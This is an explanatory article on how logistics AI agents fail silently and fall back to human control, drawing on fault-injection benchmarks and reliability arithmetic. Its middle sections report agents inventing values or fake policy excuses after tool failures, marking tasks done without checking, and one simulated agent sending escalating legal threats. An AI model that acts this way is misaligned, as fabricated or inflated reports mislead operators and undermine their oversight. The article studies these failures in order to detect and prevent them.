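# Graceful Degradation and Fallback to Human Control in Agentic Logistics Systems

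## What logistics agents do and what it means to fall back

Logistics is the work of storing goods and moving them from the firms that make them to the people who buy them. Much of it consists of small daily decisions, such as how many cases to order, which carrier to book, and what to do about a truck that never came. Planners have long used software to help them decide. More recently, some companies have let software agents make these decisions and act on them with little or no human approval.

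Such an agent may work well in conditions like those its developers expected, but poorly when a port closes or a data feed stops. The operator then needs a plan for which tasks the agent keeps and how people take over the others. Engineers use the term graceful degradation for a system that loses function in planned steps instead of failing all at once or continuing to run incorrectly.

### Forecasts, rules and agents

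An agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) defines agentic AI similarly, as agents driven by language models that plan, use tools and coordinate through language. In a supply chain, the agent reads stock levels, open orders, shipment positions and often emails and public notices. It picks an action, such as ordering 300 cases or moving a delivery to Thursday, and carries it out through the same ordering, transport and warehouse software a human clerk would use. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls and can block them.

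FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL’s missed pickup problem* describes agents already in use for missed pickups in less-than-truckload freight. Several shippers share one truck in this kind of freight, so a missed pickup disrupts the other shippers' loads. One agent contacts the carrier to find out what happened, and another uses the answer to choose what to do next. C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, says its agents now handle 95% of checks on missed pickups.

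A forecast works differently because a person reads it before anything is ordered. If the software predicts sales of 140 cases and the planner knows that the biggest customer is closing for a refit, she ignores it. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, treat this human step as the bottleneck because people must interpret the predictions and then act across disconnected systems. They say this cycle once took days and that agents can complete it in minutes. Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells supply chain software, so that estimate comes from a seller. Their description of the change is still fair, but it leaves out that the planner who slowed the process was also a check on the forecast, whether or not anyone had designed her job that way.

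A fixed rule, such as "When stock falls below 1,000 cases, order 500," also acts without a person's approval. It gives the same result every time for the same input, so its mistakes are predictable, but somebody has to foresee each situation. AlMahri and colleagues point out that older supply chain agents with hard-coded logic become brittle when a disruption falls outside their rules. A language model can read and respond to a port authority's notice that no rule covers, but it will usually produce some response whether or not it has a good one. AlMahri and colleagues warn that these models can state false information with apparent confidence and can rely on patterns from their training that do not apply to new kinds of disruption.

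Their own research system uses seven agents to find a disruption in the news, trace it through several tiers of suppliers and recommend alternatives. This took a mean of 3.83 minutes across 30 synthetic scenarios. A manager then approves, revises or overrides the recommendation before execution; without this review, the same analysis would lead directly to a purchase order.

### How far deployment had gone in 2026

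C.H. Robinson (2026) makes the largest claim, about its own product. It announced in June that its technology was "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments globally", from creating the order through routing, delivery and exceptions to paying the carrier. In fourth-party logistics (4PL), a provider runs a client's whole transport operation and coordinates the carriers and other contractors in it. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* attributes the number to Jordan Kass, president of the Managed Solutions division, and ties it to that division's 4PL customers. The 92% therefore covers only one line of business. The company's traditional freight brokerage is a separate group, which the new tools had not yet reached.

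The announcement doesn't define "autonomously" or say how often staff stepped in or corrected something afterwards, so it shows how much freight passes through the agents but not how they cope when things go wrong. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* repeats the 92% figure alongside a caution from Thomas O'Connor of the research firm Gartner, who puts AI at the "peak of inflated expectations". There is little doubt, though, that the company has changed how it works. CNA's *C.H. Robinson's shares hit record high, defying freight slump with AI-driven gains* reported in 2025 that the company was using AI to generate quotes, schedule pickups and track shipments, and that its headcount was down 10.8%. Some of the people who left may have known how to do the work by hand.

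Surveys show more modest adoption. According to the trade publication MHL News, the consultancy Capgemini found in 2026 that 22% of organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents in their supply chains, up from 16% a year before. The 16% comes from Capgemini Research Institute's *New-generation supply chain* (2025), a survey of 1,000 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. It combines the 4% that had implemented systems of several agents, the 5% already using agents, and the 7% piloting first uses. According to a note to the chart, the implementations had not reached scale. The 22% therefore includes both working systems and trials, in a sample of very large firms.

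Expectations of full automation, by contrast, fell. MHL News reports that 25% of the executives expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025, and that 84% wanted people to keep the authority to validate AI decisions. The 2025 survey also found that 66% of organisations expected agents to take most supply chain decisions within three to five years. The 66% and the 25% should not be read as a trend, because a firm can hand over most of its decisions and still be far from full automation.

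Results from other surveys vary widely. GEP's *How Far Will AI Agents Go?*, which a procurement software company produced with Economist Impact, reports that 40% of firms already use agents in cross-functional roles. In a PwC India survey of more than 150 executives, summarised in Express Computer's *Why most enterprise AI supply chain bets still aren't paying off*, 40% were still in early discussions about generative AI and 36% had no immediate plans for it. The consultancy BCG estimates that fewer than 25% of companies have reached AI maturity at scale in the supply chain. These surveys asked different people different questions, but together they suggest that trials are common among large firms and that few companies use agents to run most of their freight. C.H. Robinson is a notable exception, by its own account.

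### An invented distributor

A single worked example makes the rest easier to follow. The company and all its figures are invented.

A distributor of chilled food buys from suppliers abroad and sells to supermarkets. Its agent makes 400 decisions a day, including reorders, carrier bookings and route changes. Two planners supervise it. If both spent an eight-hour day only checking the agent's decisions, they would have 2.4 minutes for each one. In practice, they check a sample and whatever the agent passes to them.

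One product sells an average of 100 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 20, so sales fall between 80 and 120 on roughly two days in three. A new order takes nine days to arrive, so a bad order placed today may go unnoticed in the warehouse for more than a week. Customers buy about 900 cases over those nine days, and if one day's sales do not influence the next, the standard deviation of the total is 20 × √9 = 60 cases.

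Rerouting a container takes 12 steps, including finding refrigerated space elsewhere, cancelling the original truck and changing the warehouse slot. If a port closed without notice and 120 shipments were caught, rerouting them all would take 1,440 steps. In the 2025 survey by the Capgemini Research Institute, 23% of executives named port closures as the most disruptive factor for their supply chain, behind global conflicts (41%) and tariffs (31%).

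### Unfamiliar conditions

Unfamiliar conditions are inputs or circumstances outside those developers built and tested the agent to handle. Some look entirely normal on a screen. The port closure can produce four different cases in one morning.

The simplest case is a value the agent has never seen. For example, a carrier adds an emergency surcharge under a new code, or quotes a transit time of 31 days on a route that has always taken nine. An ordinary program can often catch this by comparing the value with past records.

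Problems are harder to detect when a familiar value takes on a new meaning. Suppose a carrier's feed shows "arrived at port" for a container. Normally that status means the goods will be in the warehouse in a day or two, but after a port closure it means the container is stuck behind a locked gate. A format or range check will pass the status because the value itself is normal. C.H. Robinson describes a milder version of this problem in its pricing of ocean freight. A shipper who writes "Shanghai" may mean either of two ports, one of which requires a longer haul with a toll on the way, and an agent has to work out which before it can quote.

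Sometimes a data feed breaks. If the terminal's computers go down along with the terminal, the distributor's system keeps showing the last position it received, and the agent reads an old number where there should be a gap. Broken feeds mislead people too. FreightWaves reports that before C.H. Robinson automated its missed-pickup checks, a pickup had sometimes already taken place but the confirmation had been lost between systems. Staff who could not establish the status often offered the shipment out again, and another truck set off.

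In the last case, the agent understands the situation correctly but faces a task outside its authority. Flying in the most urgent goods might be the right response to the closure, but it would cost several times the usual freight, and the distributor never authorized its agent to spend that much. The operating limits are the written conditions and amounts within which the agent may act without approval. A person must make any decision beyond them, even if the agent would have made it well.

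### Falling back

Suppose the distributor has prepared for the closure. The agent stops booking freight through the closed port but keeps reordering products that arrive by other routes. It drafts new routes for the 120 stranded shipments but doesn't send any until a planner approves them. This is graceful degradation because the company knows which functions it has lost and the rest still work.

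Each of these arrangements is a reduced mode, a planned way of working with less autonomy or simpler rules. The fallback is the reduced mode or human process that takes over when the agent should no longer act alone. A handover is the transfer of a decision or task from the agent to a person, and the return of control is the transfer back. A reduced mode does not always involve a handover. For example, a fixed formula can take over yoghurt orders without a planner having to do anything. The agent can also hand over one awkward shipment and carry on with its other work as before.

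All this is meant to prevent silent continuation, in which the agent keeps acting after its information or assumptions have failed and nobody is told. At the unprepared distributor, the agent spends the afternoon booking more containers into the closed port. Every booking is correctly formatted and confirmed, and no error appears because no software has broken.

Silent continuation can be hard to distinguish from good service. In the C.H. Robinson announcement, Kass promises that the company's system will repair itself "without an alert or a human noticing a problem first". This saves somebody a phone call if the repair is right, but if the system has misread the situation, the lack of an alert keeps anyone from finding out.

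### Why stopping is not automatically safe

Stopping a logistics agent when something goes wrong may not be safe, because the supply chain keeps moving. Many other machines can stop safely. A halted factory press, for example, can hurt nobody and can wait for an engineer. When a logistics agent halts, a ship may still be heading for a closed port, refrigerated food still needs power to keep it from spoiling, and bookings lapse if nobody confirms them. If the agent stops halfway through a 12-step rerouting, it may have cancelled one truck without booking another.

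The harm can also be delayed. If the hypothetical distributor stops ordering its product for one day, about 100 cases will be missing nine days later. That is more than the 60-case standard deviation of sales over those nine days, so stock held for ordinary swings in demand may not cover the shortage. Longer routes lengthen the delay. Mike Short, who runs global forwarding at C.H. Robinson, describes vessels that spend 15 to 35 days on the water and customers who do not want to wait weeks for the next one. He is selling faster booking, but his point also applies to an agent that stops working on the day a sailing closes.

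Passing everything to people at once can have the same effect as stopping. If two planners split 120 shipments evenly, each has 60, and 59 of those wait while she works on the first.

Carrying on can still be unsafe. Gieger and Metzger warn that a poorly governed autonomous system can make wrong decisions faster and at a larger scale, and that companies with similar data and logic could all compete for the same suppliers and transport capacity. After a port closure, for example, the agents of several food distributors might well bid against one another for the same refrigerated slots at the next port along the coast.

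For each kind of action, the designer has to ask what happens if nobody takes it for an hour, a day or a week. A reorder of yoghurt can usually wait an hour, and a price quote perhaps until tomorrow. A container that docks tonight needs a destination before the morning shift. Because the answers differ so much, a single stop button for the whole agent is too coarse a fallback.

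## How agents carry on when they should stop

The unprepared distributor's agent spent an afternoon booking containers into a closed port without any program crashing. Silent continuation like this takes several forms, which leave different traces in the records. An agent may accept a wrong value that looks normal, invent a value that a tool failed to supply, or treat part of the data as all of it. It may also misread how far an order has progressed, report a task as done without checking, or gradually stop following up on work it started.

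Much of the evidence comes from fault injection. Researchers give an agent a task they control, break one of its tools on purpose, and compare the result with runs in which the tool worked. They can also check whether the agent mentioned a problem after the fault.

### Accepting a plausible wrong value

Suppose the distributor has 500 cases in the warehouse, but a faulty stock feed reports 700 (both figures are invented). Stock is often at 700, so the number looks plausible. The agent orders 200 cases too few, equal to two days' sales, and nobody notices the shortage until that order arrives nine days later.

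*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents catch such errors. Kraishan used 24 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark, including travel booking, trading and support tickets, and broke one tool once per run. In some runs the call failed with an explicit error because the tool had timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter. In others the tool returned a value with the right type and shape but the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. Six models from three families ran 1,920 trials. Kraishan dropped 226 of them because the planned fault never occurred.

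Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded without a fault, so some of the 58.8% may be reports they would have made anyway. The rates for the three errors that came with a message were within one percentage point of each other, although each error required a different response. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message and paying less attention to what the tool had returned.

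These percentages depend on what the agents wrote, so an agent that detected a problem but wrote nothing about it would count as having missed it. A separate model read each exchange without being told whether there had been a fault, and it agreed with one human coder on 85.9% of 92 trials.

Two obvious remedies did not help. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, were 9.3 percentage points less likely than their non-reasoning counterparts to treat faults as problems. They changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. Kraishan also told two models from one family to check every tool result briefly. They detected 59.6% of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

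The wrong values did little damage to the final state of these simulated systems, partly because an agent often only repeated the value to the user. This should not reassure a distributor much, because its agent turns the stock figure directly into a purchase order.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, studied a setting closer to logistics: nine e-commerce workflows already in industrial use. They replayed a recorded run up to a chosen step, gave the agent the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an open failure, and then let it continue freely. Across 167 matched cases and ten recent models, agents succeeded about half as often with a wrong value as with the correct one, while open failures did less harm.

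The benchmark does not include outdated values, because an agent cannot tell that a value is old without a timestamp or an earlier record to compare it with. The distributor's frozen terminal feed during the port closure is such a case, so the agent may do worse there than the benchmark suggests.

### Noticing a problem without fixing it

Zhang and colleagues found that agents that recognised a suspicious value often failed to fetch it again, and those that did fetch it again did not always use the corrected value in the final answer. Adding a checking program made the agents notice and refetch suspicious values more often, but improved final success only slightly.

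A supply chain simulation shows the same gap over a longer period. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) put models in charge of an electronics importer's orders for 26 weeks. Ports became congested, a canal closed and suppliers failed, but the agent saw only symptoms such as longer waits for a berth. Before each weekly order, the agent had to write down what it thought was happening, so the researchers could compare its diagnosis with its purchase.

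Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each ran 50 scenarios. They identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but two of the four did worse overall than a base-stock rule, a standard formula that orders stock up to a fixed target level regardless of warning signs.

Some models ordered too little stock and ordered it too late. In scenarios with long port congestion, 34–43% of the problem weeks that a model had correctly diagnosed still ended in a stockout, although those were also the weeks when stockouts were hardest to avoid. The two weakest models had the fewest stockouts in such weeks, but they appear from their records to have spent more on protection than it was worth. Freezing orders until the port cleared was also an expensive mistake, because goods ordered during the congestion would have arrived as it lifted.

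For the distributor, an accurate entry in the agent's log is therefore weak evidence that the agent is handling the port closure properly. The agent might write that the port appears closed and then book another container there, and a planner who never opens the log would not notice the contradiction.

### Inventing a value after a tool fails

Sometimes a tool returns nothing usable and the agent invents an answer. For example, a planner asks when a diverted ship will sail, the carrier's system returns a blank field, and the agent answers "Thursday".

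Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, including orders and inventory. The agent needed a tool to answer, but the tool always failed and the answer was available nowhere else. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that a working tool should have been able to answer. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the agent stated a value it did not have, or gave no value but invented a reason for not giving one, such as a company policy.

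The rate depended on the agent's standing instructions. It was 10.17% with a neutral prompt and 14.10% with instructions to base the answer on the tool's result. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, it reached 24.67%, though those trials followed a slightly different procedure. None of the nine frameworks the researchers audited had a prompt with instructions for what to do when a tool failed.

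The agent's honesty depended most on whether the tool reported the failure. Under the 14.10% prompt, the agent was never dishonest when the tool's response carried an error status. It was dishonest in 45.3% of cases when the status was "ok" but a placeholder had replaced the value, and in 18.6% when the information was stale or expired.

One added instruction cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. It required the agent to write a line before its answer stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED, and it listed the results that counted as failures. Telling the agent to verify the result without giving it a way to declare failure left the rate at 6.54%. A harness can also read the status line and hold back any order that depends on a failed lookup.

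Every tool result in this benchmark was unusable, so the experiment cannot show how often an agent would write FAILED when the data was good. That rate would matter to two planners who have to deal with the false alarms. The main results also come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from simplified tools, although smaller tests on three other models gave results in the same direction.

This instruction worked when Kraishan's request to check each result did not, probably because an agent can recognise a blank or a placeholder just by reading the response. An agent needs a second source to tell whether a stock figure of 700 is right.

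### Treating partial data as complete

The port closure has stranded 120 of the distributor's shipments. Suppose its tracking system returns them in pages of 50. The agent reads only the first page, reroutes those 50 and reports that every affected shipment has a new route, even though the other 70 are still stranded.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found that partial data led to more false answers than any other fault. It tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs with a deliberately introduced fault, between 6% and 26% ended in a wrong answer stated as fact, depending on the model. With partial data, 38.3% of runs across all four models ended this way. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and gave total revenue as $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. When the operating system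 refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a false answer, and in 78.1% the agent gave no false answer and typically reported that the data was unavailable.

To test whether the content of the response led agents to fabricate answers, the researchers kept the fault at the same point and changed only what the agent received. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the response was misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it was a plain denial. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

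When the agents were told never to fabricate, false answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults but rose from 38% to 40% for partial data. The instruction gave the agents no way to know that rows were missing.

In Sethi and colleagues' main test, truncated responses produced dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time, which appears to contradict this. But those responses broke off before the requested value, so it was obvious that something was missing. Kaynar and colleagues removed rows from a table, and the shorter table still looked complete. A tracking list that ends neatly after 50 shipments is closer to the shortened table.

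The fault often lies outside the model. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biology databases and confirmed 91 silent failures, most often missing data or fields. It traced 52 to the interface through which programs query the database and 25 to the code connecting that interface to the agent. The agent generally reported an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but often said nothing about truncated results. The audit covered databases chosen for suspected problems, so it does not measure how common such failures are. It still gives the distributor a reason to request a total count with every list, because a better model will not recover rows that the connecting code has dropped.

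### Misreading the state of an order

An order can be requested, accepted, booked, loaded, delayed or delivered, and an agent that gets the stage wrong will choose the wrong next step. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes four ways a tool call can leave an agent with incorrect information. All four could occur while the distributor reroutes a container.

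- The carrier accepts a booking, but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent books again, and two trucks arrive.
- The agent cancels a warehouse slot and checks at once, before the system has updated. It sees the old slot and assumes the cancellation failed.
- The agent sends a compound request for a truck and refrigerated storage. Only the truck goes through, but the response still carries the code for success.
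- A planner moves the delivery to Friday after the agent last read the schedule. The agent then acts on a Thursday slot that no longer exists.

Some misreadings have more ordinary causes. In the error analysis of *SupChain-Bench* (2026), a supply chain management benchmark, missing warehouse status was by far the largest category, with 4,215 cases. Often a record stored the information under "status" where the program looked for "warehouse status", or an order contained several work orders and the program did not read them all. In another 974 cases, the model's answer did not match the tool's output.

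In *Vending-Bench*, an early simulation by Backlund and Petersson (2025), language models ran a vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and sending a second agent to restock it. Suppliers confirmed orders with an expected delivery date. On that date, the models often assumed in the morning that the goods had arrived, although delivery could come later in the day. When sent to restock the machine, the second agent reported that it had no goods.

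One run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. A run of Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods came, then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. Those models are now old, and their failures should not be taken as typical of agents in 2026. The cause, treating an expected arrival date as proof of arrival, is still relevant to a freight operation, where that date is only a forecast until someone scans the goods.

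### Reporting success without checking

An agent may send a booking request, receive an acknowledgement and mark the shipment as rerouted. The acknowledgement may mean only that the carrier's computer received the message. If the carrier rejects the booking an hour later, the agent's summary still lists the shipment as rerouted.

Most models in *Vending-Bench* handed restocking to the second agent and did not ask how it had gone. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer on average, which regularly asked the second agent what it had done.

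The most detailed account of unchecked success, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), covers a personal assistant in daily use rather than a logistics system. It documents 22 incidents over eight weeks. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its results to one user. Most of its 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing while it failed. Roughly 70% of the silent failures were discovered because a person read the output and thought something was wrong. The failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

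In one incident, the language model behind a weekly review failed and a simple backup program took over. The backup sent leftover headings as the review, while the status file recorded that the model had run. The result looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks. Another job never ran because someone had forgotten to add it to the schedule. It produced no log, so an error scan had nothing to find.

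The checks could also fail silently. Wu found 67 checks that had run an empty instruction for months and passed every time. During the 60-day failure, diagnostic programs lacked permission to inspect the system and returned empty results, which the assistant recorded as normal. A distributor could make the same mistake if it took an empty list of delayed shipments to mean that nothing was late, without confirming that the query had worked.

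In a different incident, an error message got into the data a model was summarising. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis that never happened at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the distributor, the same failure could turn a carrier's "service unavailable" page into a report of a carrier strike in the morning briefing.

The study covers one system, which its only author designed and runs. An AI model helped write the incident reports and the paper, and nobody independent classified the failures. Wu also selected incidents in which the automated indicators had stayed green for a time, so the study doesn't show how many faults the tests caught early. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user. Still, these cases are good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and produce wrong output, so the distributor's planners have a reason to read what the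 agent sends to carriers and customers.

### Gradually ceasing to follow up

Some agents deteriorate gradually over months, without making any single bad decision. Early on, the distributor's agent might follow up on every late container and unpaid refund. Later it might respond only to new alerts, and then to fewer of them. This could look like an improvement on a dashboard that counts errors.

Backlund and Petersson saw tool use decline over time in all the main models they tested. A full memory did not seem to explain the decline, since the day sales stopped had little relation to the day the model's memory filled up.

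*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online store for 365 days, using data on 98,843 real products, and let the agent act every 12 hours. Refunds and bad reviews arrived well after the decisions that caused them. Eight models, each running under two agent frameworks, completed 48 runs. The best combination of model and framework finished with 27.3% of the average net assets of three human participants, none of whom had run an online store before. Six of the 16 combinations finished below a simple rule-based program.

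For each combination, the researchers found the 30-day period in which the agent used the smallest share of its chances to act. That share ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%, compared with 100% for the human participants. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, and it took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows although it still had options. In another, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end date and stopped filling empty product slots with 83 days left. It corrected the mistake only after the supposed last day passed. In a representative run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept offering products unchanged after customers had returned them for refunds.

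A drop in activity is a reason to look more closely but does not prove that an agent has failed. The combination with the highest net assets used only 22.2% of its chances in its quietest 30 days. The distributor would learn more by checking whether particular late shipments and refunds had received any attention.

### What to look for in the records

The findings on order status, replenishment and long-running stores come from benchmarks close to logistics, though mostly from simulations. The work on announced and unannounced errors, invented values, partial data and the personal assistant comes mainly from other fields. None of these studies followed a freight company's agent in live use.

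The way these failures happen is most likely to carry over to logistics, because carrier and warehouse systems also return blanks, old positions, incomplete lists and success codes for half-finished work. The percentages are less likely to apply. Researchers in the fault-injection trials broke a tool on purpose, so a 14% rate of dishonest answers does not mean that 14% of a distributor's decisions would be wrong. That share also depends on how often the distributor's own tools fail.

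The distributor can start with its own logs if it compares them with a source the agent does not control. The entries below apply the findings to the distributor's fictional operation.

| Form of silent continuation | In the agent's log | In other records |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a plausible wrong value | A successful lookup, followed by an order based on the result | A stock count or supplier record that differs from the value used |
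| Inventing a value after a tool fails | A blank, garbled or redacted result, followed by a specific date, price or quantity | No source for that value in any system |
| Treating partial data as complete | A list that stops exactly at the page limit, followed by a claim about "all" shipments | A higher total in the tracking system |
| Misreading the state of an order | Restocking before an arrival scan, or two bookings minutes apart after a timeout | A different status at the carrier, or a duplicate booking |
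| Reporting success without checking | A task marked "done" with no later lookup of the order | No carrier confirmation, or a rejection that arrived afterwards |
| Gradually ceasing to follow up | Longer gaps between actions, and open tasks with no new entries | Overdue shipments and refunds that nobody has chased |

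## How errors add up over many steps

An agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail many multi-step jobs. The distributor's agent takes 12 steps to reroute a container, and a stale position or a lost reply can spoil any of them. With simple arithmetic, we can roughly estimate how many reroutes will fail and how many of those failures will go unnoticed.

### The series formula

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p and the result of one step has no effect on the next. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p. Each further step multiplies that probability by p, so all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

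If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the 12-step reroute succeeds 88.6% of the time (0.99¹²). At 95% per step, it succeeds only 54% of the time. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, applies the same formula to software agents and calculates that 20 steps at 95% each all succeed about 36% of the time.

The formula can also be used to find how reliable each step must be. If the distributor wants 99% of its reroutes to be right, each step has to succeed 99.92% of the time, which allows about one failure in 1,200 steps. When the port closure strands 120 containers, an agent with a 99% success rate per step reroutes about 106 of them correctly, while an agent with a 95% rate reroutes about 65.

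### What checks can and cannot do

Now suppose the harness checks every step, stops the run when it finds an error and passes the job to a planner. If 1% of steps fail and the checks catch 80% of failures, 1,000 runs end with about 886 clean, 91 handed over and 23 silently wrong. The 91 and the 23 are 80% and 20% of the 114 runs that contain an error. (This counts only the first error in each run. A check might catch a second error later, but that would move only about one run from silent to handed over.)

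| Steps that fail | Failures caught | Clean runs | Handed over | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 886 | 0 | 114 |
| 1% | 80% | 886 | 91 | 23 |
| 1% | 95% | 886 | 108 | 6 |
| 5% | 80% | 540 | 368 | 92 |
| 0.2% | 80% | 976 | 19 | 5 |

Better checks cut the silent errors from 23 to 6, but the number of clean runs stays at 886 because a check finds an error only after the agent has made it. Planners have to handle the other 17 runs, whose errors are now caught. To get more clean runs, the distributor needs an agent that makes fewer errors or repairs them itself.

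The table leaves out false alarms, which add up over 12 steps as errors do. If the checks wrongly flag 1% of correct steps, about 100 of the 886 clean runs will also stop and go to a planner. For the 120 stranded containers, the planners would receive about 11 reroutes with errors and 12 without. Another 3 with errors would go through undetected.

### Where the formula misleads

Steps differ in difficulty. Changing a slot in the distributor's own warehouse system is probably easier than finding refrigerated space at another port when other importers want it too. Suppose that search succeeds 90% of the time and the other eleven steps succeed 99.9% of the time. The average is still about 99% a step, and 89% of reroutes succeed. Making the eleven easy steps perfect would raise this only to 90%, but improving the search to 99% would raise it to 98%. The distributor therefore needs a failure rate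 for each step, because the average doesn't show which step to improve.

The formula also counts every failed step as a failed job, although an agent can sometimes correct an error, such as a wrong date, before the carrier confirms. If it repaired half its failures, the effective failure rate would fall to 0.5% a step and 94% of reroutes would succeed. But the agents that Zhang and colleagues studied often noticed a suspicious value without fetching it again, and some completed steps, such as cancelling a truck, are hard to undo.

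The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger problem, because one fault can cause many errors at once. If a terminal's data feed freezes, for example, the agent has an outdated position for every container at the port. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose that an average of 2.3% of reroutes go wrong without any warning. If the errors are independent, about 3 of the 120 containers get a bad route when a port closes. If every error comes from the same feed, most closures produce no bad routes, but about one in 44 produces 120. The average is the same, but two planners who can fix 3 bad routes in a morning could not keep up with 120.

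Alenezi calls pⁿ an upper bound in practice because errors are often correlated and can cascade. But if the average success rate of each step stays the same, correlation has the opposite effect, because errors that cluster affect fewer runs. In the extreme case, every step fails in 1% of runs and no step fails in the rest, so 99% of runs are error-free instead of the 88.6% given by pⁿ. Cascades make a failed run worse, since one wrong port code can corrupt everything after it, but they don't increase the number of failed runs.

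The formula can still greatly overestimate reliability, because the distributor will have measured its 99% on ordinary days, and a port closure probably lowers that rate.

### Retries and second opinions

Retrying a failed step helps if the cause has gone by the next attempt. If a booking request fails 10% of the time because of random network trouble, two attempts both fail 1% of the time and three all fail 0.1% of the time. But if half of the failures come from a terminal outage that lasts all afternoon, one retry cuts the failure rate only to about 5.3%, and more retries can't bring it below 5%. A retry can also add an error, such as a duplicate booking when the first request succeeded but the reply was lost.

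Second opinions have the same weakness. If two models each get 5% of routes wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same route only once in 400 routes. But if both read the frozen feed, they agree on the wrong position and give the planner false confidence. A phone call to the terminal is a better check because it does not depend on the feed. Averaging several answers from one model, which researchers have tried in a supply chain simulation called the Beer Game, can reduce random variation but keeps any mistake that all the answers share.

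An agent may fail the same task every time it tries. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, normally runs each of its tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could help only on the tasks with mixed results.

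*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a broader calculation from the same organisation's data, in which all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A shared fault may not be the cause, since some tasks are simply too hard for a given model. Either way, an operator who retries a failed task is less likely to succeed than if the runs were independent.

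### The half-life model

Many jobs do not divide neatly into 12 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Task length is measured by how long a human would need. The success rate therefore declines with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays.

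An agent's half-life, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), so doubling the length squares the chance. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. This is the series formula with length measured in minutes instead of steps. The distributor's agent, which has a 99% chance of success at each step, has a half-life of about 69 steps.

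The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be to achieve a higher success rate. For an agent with half-life h, the longest task it can do at success rate q is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5). An agent with a half-life of one hour can do tasks of about 19 minutes at 80% success, 9 minutes at 90% and 52 seconds at 99%.

Ord tested the idea on METR's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes and reached 80% success on 15-minute tasks. A constant hazard rate predicts 80% success at 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise, though he did not run a formal statistical comparison. Other results fit less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which supplied the data, found that tasks had to be four to six times shorter for 80% success than for 50%, while a constant hazard rate gives a factor of about three.

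Human results fit Ord's model even worse. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord compared this with a prediction of 6.25%, which he got by halving the success rate each time the task length doubled. His model squares the rate at each doubling, which gives 0.4%, so the gap between people and the model is much wider than he reported.

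In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the rate could rise or fall, and found that it fell for every AI model. With a falling rate, agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time differed by a factor of 20, so Ord called those lengths "deeply uncertain".

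A falling curve still does not prove that an agent becomes safer as it works through a task. Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard rate, can produce the same curve. Suppose half of the distributor's jobs have a 99.9% chance of success at each step and the other half have a 95% chance. About 24% of all jobs fail in the first 12 steps, but only 17% of the remaining jobs fail in the next 12. The overall failure rate falls because many of the hard jobs have already failed, although no individual job has become safer.

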